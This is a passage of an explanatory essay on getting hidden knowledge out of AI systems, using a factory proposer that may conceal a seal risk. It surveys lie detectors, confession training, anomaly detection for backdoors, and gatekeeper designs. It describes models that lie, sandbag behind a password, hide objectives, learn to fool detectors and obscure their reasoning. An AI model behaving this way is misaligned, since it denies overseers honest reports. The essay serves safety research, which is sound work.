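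The lens can also miss knowledge that the model is using. When the model had to continue a passage set in the past, it correctly used the past tense, but "past" appeared on the lens only when the researchers asked when the events took place. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass the lens in the same way. A proposer that had learned from thousands of rewarded plans to run lines cold might choose plan B without any word about seals appearing on the lens. The managers should therefore apply the lens both while the proposer is planning and while they ask it about dangers.

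### Is it enough to ask for honesty?

Wang, Treutlein and co-authors at Anthropic compared many of these approaches in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (2025). They defined a lie as a statement the model believes to be false, and used five settings in which Claude models lie. In one, the model gives wrong answers to multiple-choice questions if the user seems to want to cause harm. In another, it does badly at mathematics unless the prompt contains a password. The methods could use general training data about honesty, but no examples of honest or dishonest answers from the five settings, so the comparison is relevant to the managers, who have no labels for plan B.

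Without any intervention, the models were honest 27% of the time. Training them on conversations in which an AI admits to deceptive instructions or earlier lies raised this to 52%, and adding a prompt that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. Results varied widely by setting. The combined method reached about 80% or more in three settings, but it recovered only 58% of the lost performance in the password setting. Results were worst for the model with a hidden objective, where honesty training reached 36% and prompting alone reached 10%.

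Lie detection was harder to improve. Asking the model to judge its own statement gave an average AUROC of 0.82, and the best method, asking an honesty-trained version of the model the same question, reached 0.88. Probes, random noise in the activations and a separate "honest persona" all did worse than simple prompting and training.

A score of 0.88 is far from a dependable safety check. Suppose the scores for lies and truths follow bell curves of equal width, and the managers accept false alarms on 10% of honest statements. The managers would then catch about 65% of the lies. If 10 out of 1,000 plans came with a lie about a danger, they would catch six or seven, miss three or four, and investigate 99 honest plans.

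If the managers train the detector on their own examples, it may still miss types of lie that those examples don't include. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of training on open models in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings, trained detectors on half of the types of lie and tested them on the rest. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training, but reached only 0.70–0.75 on new ones, barely better than a prompt. Detectors trained on other lies were almost useless for recognising a model that underperformed on purpose, which is close to what a proposer does when it hides what it can predict.

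The detectors seem to have learned the surface features of particular lies. Hopkins and colleagues suggest two other explanations. A model may have no access to the real cause of its answer, and so be inventing an explanation rather than hiding one. Or playing a role may change what the model believes. Both possibilities make it hard to say which statements are lies, and a second check with GPT-5 changed about a quarter of their labels.

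Larger models generally did better. Qwen3-235B, the largest model described, reached 0.98–0.99 with a simple prompt and no special training. Models also recognised lies better when asked about another AI than when asked about themselves. The managers could therefore show the proposer its own safety report and ask whether the AI that wrote it was lying.

But lie detectors work only on statements, so they can't catch a proposer that never mentions the seal. The managers first have to get the proposer to make a claim, such as "I know of nothing that would raise the risk of plan B above 1%."

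Using a detector as a source of rewards adds another danger, because training may teach the proposer to fool it. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, found that training against a lie detector reduced deception when the detector caught a large share of lies, the model learned from responses it hadn't just produced itself, and a strong penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour. Otherwise, the model could learn to evade the detector. The managers would be wise to keep at least one detector out of training, so that they have one the proposer hasn't learned to satisfy.

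### Rewarding a confession

OpenAI tried rewarding candour separately from task performance. After a model finishes a task, it writes a second output, a *confession*, which lists what a good answer should have done and whether the answer did it. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and the model keeps any reward it got for the task even if it confesses to cheating (Barak, Wu et al., *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, 2026).

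They argue that honesty is then usually the easiest way to earn the second reward. Suppose that on a hard programming task, a real solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance. Training on the task favours the trick. In the confession, a lie might also fool the judge half the time, but the model can instead admit the trick and show exactly how it worked. If the judge accepts that evidence more than half the time, an honest confession earns more reward than a lie.

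To test this, OpenAI used a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences of specified lengths, and it learned to put the required number after each sentence whether or not the sentence had that many words. As training went on, the judge got worse at spotting these failures in the answers. The same judge scored the confessions, but their accuracy rose to nearly 100%, because a failure is easy to verify once someone has pointed it out.

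Training made confessions of bad behaviour more frequent in most of the other tests. It appeared to make them worse in a test where the model deliberately gave wrong answers so that its score wouldn't rule out its deployment. In most of the failures on that test, the model admitted to the wrong answers but not to its reason for giving them. The managers would need the reason, because "plan B may have problems" wouldn't tell them about the seal.

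A second way to monitor a model is to read its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In many of the tests, a monitor that read confessions did worse than one that read the chain of thought. Barak and colleagues note that a chain of thought can reveal things beyond the questions people thought to ask, which are all that a confession answers. But confessions still worked for models that wrote no chain of thought. That could become important, since OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor.

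In the factory, the proposer would have to confess before the plan runs, and the managers would use the confession to reject the plan. That breaks the arrangement under which confessing doesn't reduce the proposer's reward. The managers could keep the rewards separate in training, by rewarding the proposer for output in a simulation whatever it confesses, and act on its confessions only after training. This relies on the proposer continuing to confess once a confession loses it 30 units of output. It may stop if it wants output and realises that the rules have changed.

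The judge also has to be able to verify the confession. If the proposer can prove its warning about a seal by cracking a spare one in a freezer, training rewards honesty. But a judge that can only consult the checking model will reject the true warning and accept the claim that plan B is safe, so training would teach the proposer to confess whatever the checking model already predicts.

### Explaining the computation itself

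The Alignment Research Center has taken a more mathematical approach since 2021. Its work on *mechanistic anomaly detection* starts from the idea that the same prediction can have different causes. In ordinary cases, the predictor outputs a video showing a diamond because it predicts that the diamond will be on the pedestal. If a plan puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the predictor outputs the same video for a different reason. A sufficiently precise explanation of the ordinary cases wouldn't cover this one, so a program could flag the plan without translating any of the predictor's concepts into human ones.

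Such a program needs an explanation that a computer can use. The Alignment Research Center has described its focus as trying to combine formal verification with *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how networks compute their outputs. The center's paper on defending against *backdoors*, hidden triggers that change what a network does, shows that some classes of simple functions can be defended efficiently. For networks in general, though, an attacker with certain cryptographic tools could hide a trigger so well that no efficient method would detect it. This result rules out an efficient method that works for every possible network, although ordinary training may never produce anything so well hidden.

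More recent work estimates how often a network will behave in a particular way. The usual method is to run the network on many inputs and count. If a network gives a dangerous output once in a million inputs, a thousand runs will almost certainly miss it. A *mechanistic estimate* uses the network's structure. If the dangerous output needs two independent conditions, each of which occurs once in a thousand inputs, someone who has found both conditions can calculate the one-in-a-million rate without ever observing the output.

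The Alignment Research Center reports developing fairly general methods of this kind that can compete with sampling on problems involving averages of random products. It has also partnered with the contest platform AIcrowd on the White-Box Estimation Challenge, which invites the public to improve its estimates for small networks with random weights. According to PulseAugur's *ARC details AI alignment research pipeline using mechanistic estimators*, a second-hand summary, the longer-term plan is to watch a network as it trains and use the structure that appears to guide the estimator, which could then predict the chance of a catastrophic failure before one shows up in the outputs.

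This would suit the managers very well if it worked at scale, because it doesn't depend on the proposer's cooperation or on labels from people who might be fooled. But random networks have learned nothing about the world, so these results don't yet show any knowledge being recovered. An alarm from anomaly detection would also show only that the proposer's forecast for plan B has an unusual cause, not that the cause is the seal. It could just as well be a harmless improvement.

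### Facts that researchers already have

The researchers in these experiments already knew the facts they were trying to recover, or could check them. They chose the secret word, wrote the code that removed the diamond and had the correct answers to the multiple-choice questions. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), three of the four teams found a model's objective without having been told it, but the organisers had planted that objective. None of these experiments recovered a true prediction about an action's consequences that the researchers didn't already have.

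They had to plant facts to be able to score the methods, but planted facts may be unusually easy to find. Researchers at Anthropic found that simple probes could detect when models with a planted trigger were about to misbehave. They attributed this to how prominently the models represented the coming misbehaviour, and left open whether the same would be true of deception that arose naturally. Cywiński and colleagues expect that secrets a model picks up during complex training may be spread more widely through its network.

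The proposer's knowledge about the seal also differs in kind from a secret word. It may be a 20% forecast based on thousands of accident reports, with no single activation that stands for "the seal will crack". In most of the experiments, researchers look for a word or a yes-or-no answer. An internal readout of "leak" for plan B doesn't show whether the risk is 20% or 0.5% unless someone has calibrated the readout on plans with known risks.

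A test rig would allow a more relevant experiment. Engineers could prepare 200 plans that nobody has run and whose outcomes they can't predict well. For each plan, they would record three leak forecasts: their own model's, the one the proposer states, and the one read from its activations. Then they would run the plans with nobody near the rig. If the forecast read from the activations was more accurate than the other two, the engineers would have recovered knowledge that they lacked and the proposer hadn't disclosed. To test whether the method still works when the proposer has something to gain, they could reward it for getting certain plans approved and repeat the experiment.

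## If the proposer tells the truth, can reviewers understand and use it?

Suppose the proposer honestly reports what it predicts about plan B and answers every question as well as it can. If it forecasts 20% because a seal cracks in the cold, the managers can understand that in a minute and add the seal to the checking model. But the forecast may come from a pattern in thousands of accident reports that nobody has put into words. The proposer could then be right about the risk but unable to explain why, like an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument.

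### Learning with the help of AI assistants

Christiano and colleagues consider having AI assistants teach people what the AI knows. They use "doing science" to mean anything people do to improve their understanding of the world, from reading a book to running an experiment. The assistants would speed this up and report their findings honestly. People who learned enough could then recognise tampering that used to fool them. In the factory, an assistant might notice that leaks are common in plants that use one brand of seal, propose a freezer test and explain the result to the reviewers.

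This could be expensive, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network step by step to fit its training data, keeps whatever improves the predictions, whether or not anyone could explain it. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The second system could well cost much more to train. Biologists might end up with networks that predict living things very well, without knowing anything about the networks except that they work.

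This comparison is only an intuition. Christiano and colleagues accept that someone might still show that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can. They reject the method anyway, because they want one that needs only slightly more computation than training the same system without safeguards. Developers would then have no economic reason to choose the riskier system. A method that needs ten times as much computation may work well, but it gives no protection against a competitor who skips it.

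A single factory can apply a looser standard. The managers can already stop plan B by believing the 20% figure, so they would pay for an explanation mainly to gain 30 extra units from each cold run after fitting a better seal. If the explanation and seal together cost 3,000 units, the gains cover that cost after 100 cold runs. The managers also need to understand only what matters for their own line, which should cost far less to explain than everything the proposer has learned. A regulator could require explanations from every factory so that none gained by skipping them.

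But the argument doesn't limit the time or resources an explanation might require. If explaining a forecast takes a thousand times the resources of making it, or takes a year when the order is due next week, even careful managers will be left with a number they can't check.

### Searching for the most useful correction

*Imitative generalization* is an attempt to get explanations at the price of gradient descent. The search looks directly for changes to people's own understanding, where ordinary training would look for a network that predicts well. Christiano and colleagues describe three steps:

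1. Define a space of changes that people could make to their model of the world.
2. Train a network to predict, for any such change, what forecasts people would make after adopting it.
3. Search the space for the change that leads to the best forecasts.

The second step is there because the search may try millions of changes, and nobody could study them all. The search also favours changes that people find plausible to begin with. In symbols, it looks for

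$$z^*=\arg\max_z\left[\log P_H(z)+\sum_i\log P_H(y_i\mid x_i,z)\right].$$

Here $z$ is a change, $P_H(z)$ is how plausible people find it in advance, and $P_H(y_i\mid x_i,z)$ is the probability that people who had adopted the change would give to the actual outcome $y_i$ in situation $x_i$.

Suppose the search finds records of 50 cold runs at other plants, ten of which leaked. People using the original checking model estimate a 0.3% chance of a leak per run, while people who have learned that cold seals crack estimate 20%. The records are about 260 trillion times as likely under the second estimate as under the first, so the correction ends up more probable unless people thought it almost impossible before seeing the records.

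The plausibility term matters when two changes fit equally well. If all the cold runs took place in January and all the warm runs in other months, the rule "lines leak in January" fits the records as well as the rule about seals. People find the January rule much less plausible, since a date can't crack a seal, so the search picks the rule about seals. The choice matters a lot if plan B runs in July, because the January rule would not predict a leak then.

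Imitative generalization is the closest existing proposal for moving an AI's knowledge into a checking model, because it outputs a correction to that model. It also improves on asking for explanations, because an explanation that sounds convincing but doesn't help people predict gets a low score. If the checking model is a program, a computer can run the corrected version, so the managers need people only to judge whether a change is plausible and what it means.

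This idea is far from ready to use. The best change may be too large for anyone to read without AI help, and the search can find the seal only if somebody has records of cold runs. Christiano and colleagues call the idea even more speculative than AI-assisted science. The essay *notes on learning the prior* treats an earlier form of it as an instructive exercise, not a complete plan.

### A specification with nothing to attach to

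Even if the search works, the best-predicting model may not represent the things people care about. Christiano and colleagues hope the search would add, say, the behaviour of transistors to people's model while "diamond" and "robber" kept their meanings. In the worst case, the new model has no variable for either. People could use it to predict the video but not to tell whether the diamond is in the room. It might be worse still if the model kept a variable called "diamond" but its meaning changed and nobody noticed.

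A safety specification depends on such variables. Suppose the factory's specification allows at most a 1% chance that anyone in the hall spends more than ten minutes in air with over 100 milligrams of solvent (toluene) per cubic metre. The new model tracks every molecule in the plant and predicts very accurately, but it has no variables for "hall", "solvent" or "anyone". Engineers have to define each of these in terms of molecules before a program can evaluate the specification.

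The hall is easy to define as a range of coordinates, provided its walls don't move. A toluene molecule is seven carbon and eight hydrogen atoms bonded in a certain pattern, and 100 milligrams of toluene contains about $6.5\times10^{20}$ molecules. But a program that counts every toluene molecule in the hall will include those in a sealed drum. A 200-litre drum holds about 173 kilograms, which in a hall of 2,000 cubic metres comes to nearly 900 times the limit. The program would reject every plan that stored a drum there, so the engineers would soon notice and change it to count only molecules in the air.

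"Anyone" is harder to define, because people constantly exchange molecules with their surroundings. Suppose the engineers define a person as an upright, moving arrangement of warm tissue, and the program finds every worker in a year of ordinary shifts using this definition. The program then simulates 1,000 equally likely futures for plan B. Vapour overcomes workers in 200 of them. In 195 of those, the workers collapse within five minutes and are no longer upright or moving, so the program finds nobody in the hall at the ten-minute mark. It counts only the other five futures, puts the risk at 0.5% and approves the plan.

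The particle model got every leak right. The exploitable error is in the translation, so reviewing the model wouldn't reveal it. The direct translator in the Game of Life example also adds up the probabilities of all the histories that contain a pattern, so its answers are only as good as its patterns.

Christiano and colleagues use examples from physics because they are easy to picture, but think such a clean mismatch is unlikely. If it did occur, ordinary scientific methods would probably handle it unusually well. They also imagine an AI that predicts society from principles about how ideas spread, without representing any individual person. They worry most about models whose regularities are too messy for people to recognise as concepts. The proposer might get its 20% from a tangle of correlations among maintenance budgets, weather and the wording of accident reports, none of which corresponds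 to a seal.

### Do real systems share our concepts?

The evidence so far is mixed. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) took a model that predicted planetary orbits very accurately and gave it a little extra training to predict the forces acting on the planets. A model that had organised its knowledge around Newton's laws should have learned this easily, but the formula that matched this model's force predictions was nonsensical.

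Good predictions therefore don't guarantee familiar concepts. But this model may just have learned shortcuts that work for orbits, rather than a strange theory of gravity. Models that did better on tests of this kind also did better when retrained for new tasks that depended on the same underlying laws. This is some reason to expect systems with a wide range of uses to learn something closer to those laws, which people may recognise more easily.

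*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could accurately read many human chess concepts from the network of AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. This evidence suggests that a complete mismatch between human and AI concepts is unlikely. But chess is a favourable case because people and machines share the same board and pieces, and a system that shares most of our concepts may still rely on others that we lack.

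### Would people recognise the right translation?

Christiano and colleagues think people might be able to recognise a correct translation even if they couldn't have found it. They imagine that aliens simulating our universe give us the program, a computer to run it on and the software that turns it into video. Working out the simulation's rules from scratch might take us tens of thousands of years. But if we could watch the program run, we might work out in a few years which parts of it correspond to tables and people, and the right answer might "click into place" once we had it.

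This is hard to turn into a training signal. Gradient descent needs a score for every translation tried, and nobody can study each one for years. A network trained to imitate people's judgement could supply the scores, but the search would then favour any translation that network scored highly, even if it was wrong. Defining a person as something upright and moving would score well, because that definition is correct on every ordinary shift.

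People might catch such errors by checking whether the answers are consistent. If the translation shows four workers in the hall and then none, though nobody has gone through a door, it contains an error. Christiano and colleagues suggest building checks like this into training. If a reporter described tampering in the vault in one case but not in an almost identical one where the tampering was harder to see, that would suggest it was reporting what people could detect. Their counterexample is a reporter that learns to give consistent false answers. They suspect this could take less computation than translating if the AI's model is complicated enough, but they call the argument "very far from watertight".

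Another of their ideas relies on a translation fitting only one model. A reporter that reads particular variables inside the proposer should produce nonsense if engineers connect it to a network that arranges its knowledge differently. A human simulator needs only the predicted video, so it works with almost any predictor. Training could therefore penalise a reporter for working with too many predictors. But a human simulator could learn to recognise its own predictor and answer nonsensically when connected to any other. This is easy if the predictor is simple to describe, as a model of physics might be even with a huge number of particles.

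Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that some method works in the worst case. But the managers don't need a method that works in every case, and a consistency check that would expose the vanishing workers seems well worth having.

### Does explaining get easier as systems get smarter?

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, is more optimistic. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) suggests that instead of deploying their most powerful networks, people should use them to discover knowledge and algorithms, then have the networks write these out as software with a proof that it meets a specification. Cats can't write down any of what they know, while people can put a modest part of it into code. He conjectures that more intelligent networks can write down a larger share of what they know, so a system close to superintelligence would be very good at it.

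If he is right, reviewers could use a program they didn't understand, because a proof checker of about 300 lines would confirm that it met the specification. Tegmark reported in November 2025 that AI systems could write both the program and the proof for 82% of test problems in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. This shows that AI can write verified software, but it doesn't test the conjecture, because the problems came with a specification and didn't require a network to work out what it knew. The cold line also needs a specification that defines harm, and establishing a fact about a real seal takes a freezer test as well as a proof.

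Even if a system can explain a growing share of what it knows, the amount it leaves unexplained could grow. A system that knows 1,000 relevant facts and can write down half of them leaves out 500, while one that knows 100,000 and can write down 99% leaves out 1,000. Any of the omitted facts might allow a dangerous plan.

Researchers could test the conjecture by asking a series of increasingly capable models to write down, as a program, everything they know about a type of machine. They could then compare each program's forecasts for new runs with those of the model that wrote it. If Tegmark is right, the programs' forecasts will become as accurate as the models'. If the objection about computation is right, the gap will stay or widen unless researchers use far more computation on the programs.

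### What chess and Go players have learned

The best evidence that people can learn what a superhuman system knows comes from board games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero's internal activations for chess concepts without deciding in advance which ones to look for. They kept the concepts that seemed new to human players and that another network could learn from examples. Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that depended on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and were tested on new positions.

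All four players improved, which is good evidence that people can learn some of AlphaZero's extra knowledge. The peer-reviewed 2025 version presents this as proof that a machine can teach new concepts even at the highest human level. But four players is a very small sample, and the researchers had already discarded the concepts that looked hardest to teach. That made sense for a teaching experiment, but in the factory, the discarded concepts could include the one that explains plan B's risk.

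Go players have had longer to learn from AI. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) studied professional games from 1980 to 2026 and measured the "tension" of each position, which is high when many unsettled parts of the board depend on each other. Tension changed little until 2007, began to rise in 2008, peaked in the years after the AI system AlphaGo beat a top professional in 2016, and then settled at a higher level than before. Professionals now play with almost as much tension as Leela Zero, a strong Go engine.

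The rise began well before AlphaGo, so AI can't fully explain it, although weaker Go programs were already improving by then. Human error rates still climb as fights accumulate in the middle of a close game, while the tournament engines' error rates stay low. Cerioli and colleagues cautiously conclude that people have learned to enter more complex positions but still find them harder to handle. Similarly, reviewers who have watched a hundred of the proposer's unusual plans succeed might get used to approving such plans before they can judge them.

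Language models may make better teachers. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), models can now explain their moves in English. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that a model should track what its student already understands and choose explanations just beyond that. The model could also coin a word for a concept that people lack and teach it through examples and questions.

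They warn that a conversation may leave out important things, and that their approach is less suited to high-stakes safety work, particularly with deceptive models. If the proposer is honest, deception is no longer a worry, but the conversation may still leave gaps. Each reviewer would also have a different conversation, and it is hard to test whether someone has learned an idea that no other person understands. The managers could at least ask reviewers to forecast the results of new runs on the test rig before and after the lessons. If their forecasts don't improve, they have probably learned only to repeat the explanation.

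### Warnings without a reason

The managers may be able to avoid the seal failure without understanding it. An honest proposer could submit a coarse correction: "Below 5 °C, the risk of harm is at least 20%, for reasons I can't explain." The checking model already has a temperature variable, so a program can add the rule to a copy of the model, and plan B then fails the check. Reviewers can test the warning by running the empty rig in the cold, without knowing which part will break.

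Christiano and colleagues would accept answers with gaps of this kind. In one of their examples, an AI knows that viruses cause flu, while its overseers think miasma, or bad air, causes it. If ten guests fall ill after a party and miasma is the overseers' only explanation for such clusters, the AI should report miasma, unless someone poisoned the guests. The overseers never learn about viruses, but the AI could still tell them which houses to avoid.

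A coarse correction usually blocks too much. Suppose the company has four similar lines, and only one has a seal old enough to crack. If the checking model doesn't include the age of seals, a rule based on temperature stops all four from running cold, and the company loses up to 30 units per run on each of the three safe lines. Nobody replaces the old seal, because nobody knows it is the problem. Testing each line separately would narrow the warning. But if the dangerous plans have nothing in common that the checking model can represent, the proposer can only warn about them one at a time.

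The proposer's definition of "harm" also has to match the managers'. If its definition covers only people who are upright and moving, it will honestly estimate plan B's risk at 0.5% and give no warning.

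## Can a safety design do without the proposer's knowledge?

All the methods so far try to get knowledge out of the proposer. The managers could instead choose a design in which its extra knowledge doesn't matter. They could build a proposer that knows nothing the checking model doesn't, reject every plan the checking model can't show to be safe, or have a second AI with no aims of its own judge the plans.

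### A planner that knows only the model

Before he wrote his ARIA thesis, Dalrymple sketched a design called an *open agency architecture*. One part learns a model of the world that teams of people can understand. A separate planner, whose only source of information is that model, searches inside it for good plans.

This would stop plan B, which the proposer chooses only because it has learned something the model lacks. A planner that knew only the model would expect more output from plan A, so it would submit that instead. It couldn't deliberately exploit the model's errors, but it could still choose a risky plan because of them. For example, it would submit plan C, which the model ranks first although its real risk is 25%.

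Dalrymple thought people were much more likely to succeed in building a model of this kind than in eliciting latent knowledge from a network trained end to end to act. He pointed to MuZero, a DeepMind system that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan. MuZero could probably beat GPT-4 at Go, so separating the model from the planner needn't make a system weak. He acknowledged that nobody had trained MuZero's model to be readable. He also expected people to find out before deploying anything if they couldn't build a good enough model. The seal is a reason to doubt this, because a model with one part missing can look complete to everyone who reads it.

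### What the planner could work out for itself

Dalrymple conceded that a planner might get more out of the model than people put into it. It might reason that if this is the best theory people have, the real dynamics must differ from it in some particular way. Suppose the factory's model includes a small overnight loss of pressure as measurement noise. A good enough reasoner might notice that the noise appears only below 5 °C and infer a leak, and it would then again predict better than the model.

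He wanted to patch such holes and expected few of them. He thought existing data leave most open questions in physics unsettled, so even a reasoner with enormous computing power couldn't deduce the answers. He also expected the superhuman ingenuity to go into engineering, which mostly uses known science, rather than discovering new laws.

Dalrymple's argument is fairly convincing for fundamental physics. But plenty of existing data already settle how a cold seal behaves, and the managers' model leaves that behaviour out. The argument therefore applies to the factory only if the planner has never seen those data.

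A proposer pretrained on much of the written record has seen facts that the checking model lacks. It has probably read about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal failed on a cold morning, so it doesn't have to deduce the danger from the checking model. Engineers can't easily filter out such dangerous knowledge, because they would have to know that seals matter before they could remove the texts about seals. To be sure the proposer lacks this knowledge, they would have to train it from scratch inside the checking model.

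That could take a huge amount of computation, since a planner that learns by trial and error has to run the model many times. Dalrymple's plan called for a model that went down to quantum chemistry. A commenter with years of experience in such simulations objected that simulating a cube of material one nanometre across can take days on hundreds of processor cores. A factory could use a much coarser model, but each simplification could leave something out.

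### Where Dalrymple and ARIA stand in 2026

Dalrymple had given up the ignorant planner by 2024, when his gatekeeper workflow started from copies of a frontier model. He now treats broad knowledge as a safety advantage. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, a 2026 dialogue with an interviewer called Vals, Dalrymple (under his online name, davidad) argues that it matters a great deal that current models absorbed human literature before they began to optimise for goals. His example of a "cold, non-reflective, amoral optimizer" is AlphaZero, which learned only by playing. Engineers would have to train the ignorant planner in much the same way. He puts the remaining risk from AI at 5–8%, which he still considers unacceptable.

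Dalrymple gives a reason in a second dialogue, Alfour and davidad's *Is there a natural abstraction of good?* He thinks the most efficient way for a system to become good at strategy turned out to involve learning and correcting nearly all human concepts, including moral ones. His evidence is thin, since he regained confidence in this view largely by talking to language models about it, and Gabriel Alfour objected that the answers people get from models closely reflect their own psychology. Dalrymple also agreed that models still often try to deceive their users. He wouldn't use them in critical systems without requiring formal verification tools, though these tools can't reveal what the checking model leaves out.

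ARIA's programme, now directed by Ammann with Dalrymple as technical advisor, has moved away from factories. It has dropped a planned second round of funding for physical systems, which was meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy powerful AI than a general chat service. ARIA says rapid progress disproved the hypothesis that developers might keep high-risk systems from becoming openly available. A gatekeeper can't protect anyone from a system that people can run without it. First-round projects can still finish, including one whose team interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains.

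Ammann also thinks a timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The programme ends in late 2027, and she lists as an open question whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030. The programme may well give the managers better tools for writing a checking model and proving things about it, but its first demonstrations will be in cybersecurity, where missing seals aren't the problem.

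### Refusing what the model cannot rule out

Dalrymple's architecture also included worst-case judgement, which doesn't require an ignorant proposer. Someone who tosses a bent coin, for example, may know only that the chance of heads is between 30% and 70%. Dalrymple wanted world models to keep such ranges, using sets of probability distributions called *credal sets*. A checking program then evaluates each plan using the least favourable distribution in the set, as with the harm bound.

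Suppose the managers know that the cold might make something leak but have no idea how likely that is. The set then includes every chance of a leak from 0 to 100%. Suppose also that a leak can hurt someone only if the extractor fan has failed, which happens on 0.3% of days. Even a certain leak adds at most 0.3 percentage points to plan B's other risks of 0.5%, so the plan passes with a total risk of at most 0.8%. Without the fan, the highest chance of a leak in the set would put the risk at 100%.

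The set keeps ordinary probabilities for things people understand, such as the fan. Otherwise every plan would fail, since all the air in the hall could in principle rush into one corner. Dalrymple hoped that whatever trick a dangerous planner tried, some member of the set would represent it clearly enough for the plan to fail, while enough useful plans still passed. A sympathetic reader told him that achieving this was most of the difficulty, and that if he was right, a small working example should be possible. Dalrymple agreed. Two years after helping to write an explanation of Dalrymple's proposal, another supporter said his main concern was its complete lack of prototypes.

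Judging a plan by the worst distribution in a set doesn't help if every distribution leaves out the danger. If the managers have never thought of leaks, all their distributions may put plan B's risk at 0.5%. They could add a distribution in which anything may happen once the line runs under untried conditions. Plan B would then fail the check because the line has never run cold, even if nobody knows about the seals.

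### Flaws that nobody has found

Commenters on Dalrymple's plan discussed a rule like this for software. One asked for a very modest guarantee, that a screen would correctly show which program was running on a computer. Would the world model have to contain every *zero-day* (a flaw that attackers can exploit before the program's makers know about it) that could falsify the display?

Another commenter answered that it wouldn't, because training could reject and penalise any action unless the model was highly confident that the action didn't exploit a flaw. The AI would then learn to prefer simple actions that are easy to verify. The first commenter agreed that it seems easier to show that one action almost certainly doesn't exploit a flaw than to show that a whole system has none. But he doubted that anyone was close to doing even this while staying competitive, and the commenter who had suggested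 the rule thought it was a wide-open question how much useful work an AI could do under it.

For example, suppose a plan relies on 30 programs, and the managers can establish only that each has at most a 0.1% chance of containing a flaw that the plan would trigger. They don't know how the flaws are related, so they have to add the chances. The total is 3%, which is too high for the plan to pass, even if none of the programs has a flaw. If 25 of the programs came with proofs that ruled such flaws out, the other five would add at most 0.5%, and the plan could pass. In late 2025, Dalrymple told ARIA that his leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections in systems such as power grids and waterworks.

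This is harder in a physical plant. One critic found it quite implausible that anyone could build and run a provably safe robot factory with Dalrymple's approach, and thought AI would have to do at least that to be useful. The managers would give up 30 units on every cold run, even on lines with good seals. They would also have to test every new solvent, supplier or belt speed. It takes 299 harmless runs in a row to show with 95% confidence that a plan's risk is below 1%. If 60 plans a year involve something new, that comes to about 18,000 test runs, or 49 a day. Faced with the lost units and this much testing, managers would soon start making exceptions.

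Even a strict rule has a gap, because it only catches what the model can identify as unfamiliar. Suppose the line ran cold for a month years ago, when its seals were new. The model tracks temperature but not seal age, so it classifies cold running as familiar. Plan B passes, and the old seal cracks. Worst-case judgement makes the managers cautious only about differences their model can represent.

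### A predictor with no aims

The managers could also replace their small checking model with an AI that knows about as much as the proposer, but this helps only if they can trust its predictions. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) examines how people might safely use powerful predictors without solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. It suggests asking for predictions that are useful in themselves, such as what human researchers would write about a problem. It also warns that the predictor might expect that another AI with its own aims wrote the text.

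Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants a predictor that people can ask directly about the facts. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) compares his "Scientist AI" to the laws of physics, which can be used to predict what happens but have no preference about it. Scientist AI learns only to estimate how probable a statement is, given some context and all its data. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to build it. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts it with assistants, which developers train to please people and so to "care" about the effects of their answers.

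The predictor's training data distinguish claims from facts. If a manufacturer's brochure describes a seal as safe down to −20 °C, the data list this as something the manufacturer wrote. They list it as a fact only if someone has established it. The predictor learns to explain why people write what they do. For example, the manufacturer may have tested the seal, or may just want to sell it. The managers can then ask the predictor whether plan B is likely to hurt anyone, instead of what an engineer would write about it.

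Bengio lets the predictor answer true, false or unknown. Future harm is uncertain, so the managers would ask about a probability, such as whether plan B's risk is below 1% given everything in the data. That is either true or false, even if working it out takes a lot of computation. Bengio argues that with enough data and computation, the predictor's confident answers will be right. It may still answer "unknown" about things it knows, but he says "it does not lie" when it makes a confident claim.

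Bengio doesn't claim to have solved the elicitation problem, but he thinks this is enough for safety, because the managers can reject any plan that doesn't get a confident "true". If the predictor left out information about the seal, the factory would lose only output, though it could lose a great deal. In the worst case he describes, the predictor confirms only what people could have deduced for themselves, so the managers would reject every plan whose safety depends on knowledge that people lack.

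Bengio's claim that the predictor won't lie is harder to accept. Like the human simulator in the vault, a predictor that had learned "what careful people would consider established" would fit every correct training label as well as one that had learned the truth, and would confidently repeat people's mistakes. Bengio's argument concerns what happens as data and computation grow without limit, and he admits he can't completely rule out that the meaning of the predictor's statements drifts. He suggests tests that compare its use of words with that of an ordinary language model. These would catch a predictor that used "safe" in a bizarre way, but probably not one that used it as people do, mistakes included.

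Bengio also has to show that training won't produce a predictor with hidden aims. He argues that predictors which manipulate people towards a goal are so rare among all possible predictors that training is very unlikely to hit on one by chance. He compares this to winning at Go by playing at random. If only one move in a hundred is good enough to win, and a game takes about a hundred moves, a random player wins with probability $0.01^{100}=10^{-200}$. Training does find winning Go programs, which are just as rare, because it rewards winning. The argument therefore depends on never rewarding manipulation. Bengio's conditions are meant to ensure this: the predictor must not influence the world during training, and training must not reward it for reducing its errors after deployment.

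### A bound on harm from rival theories

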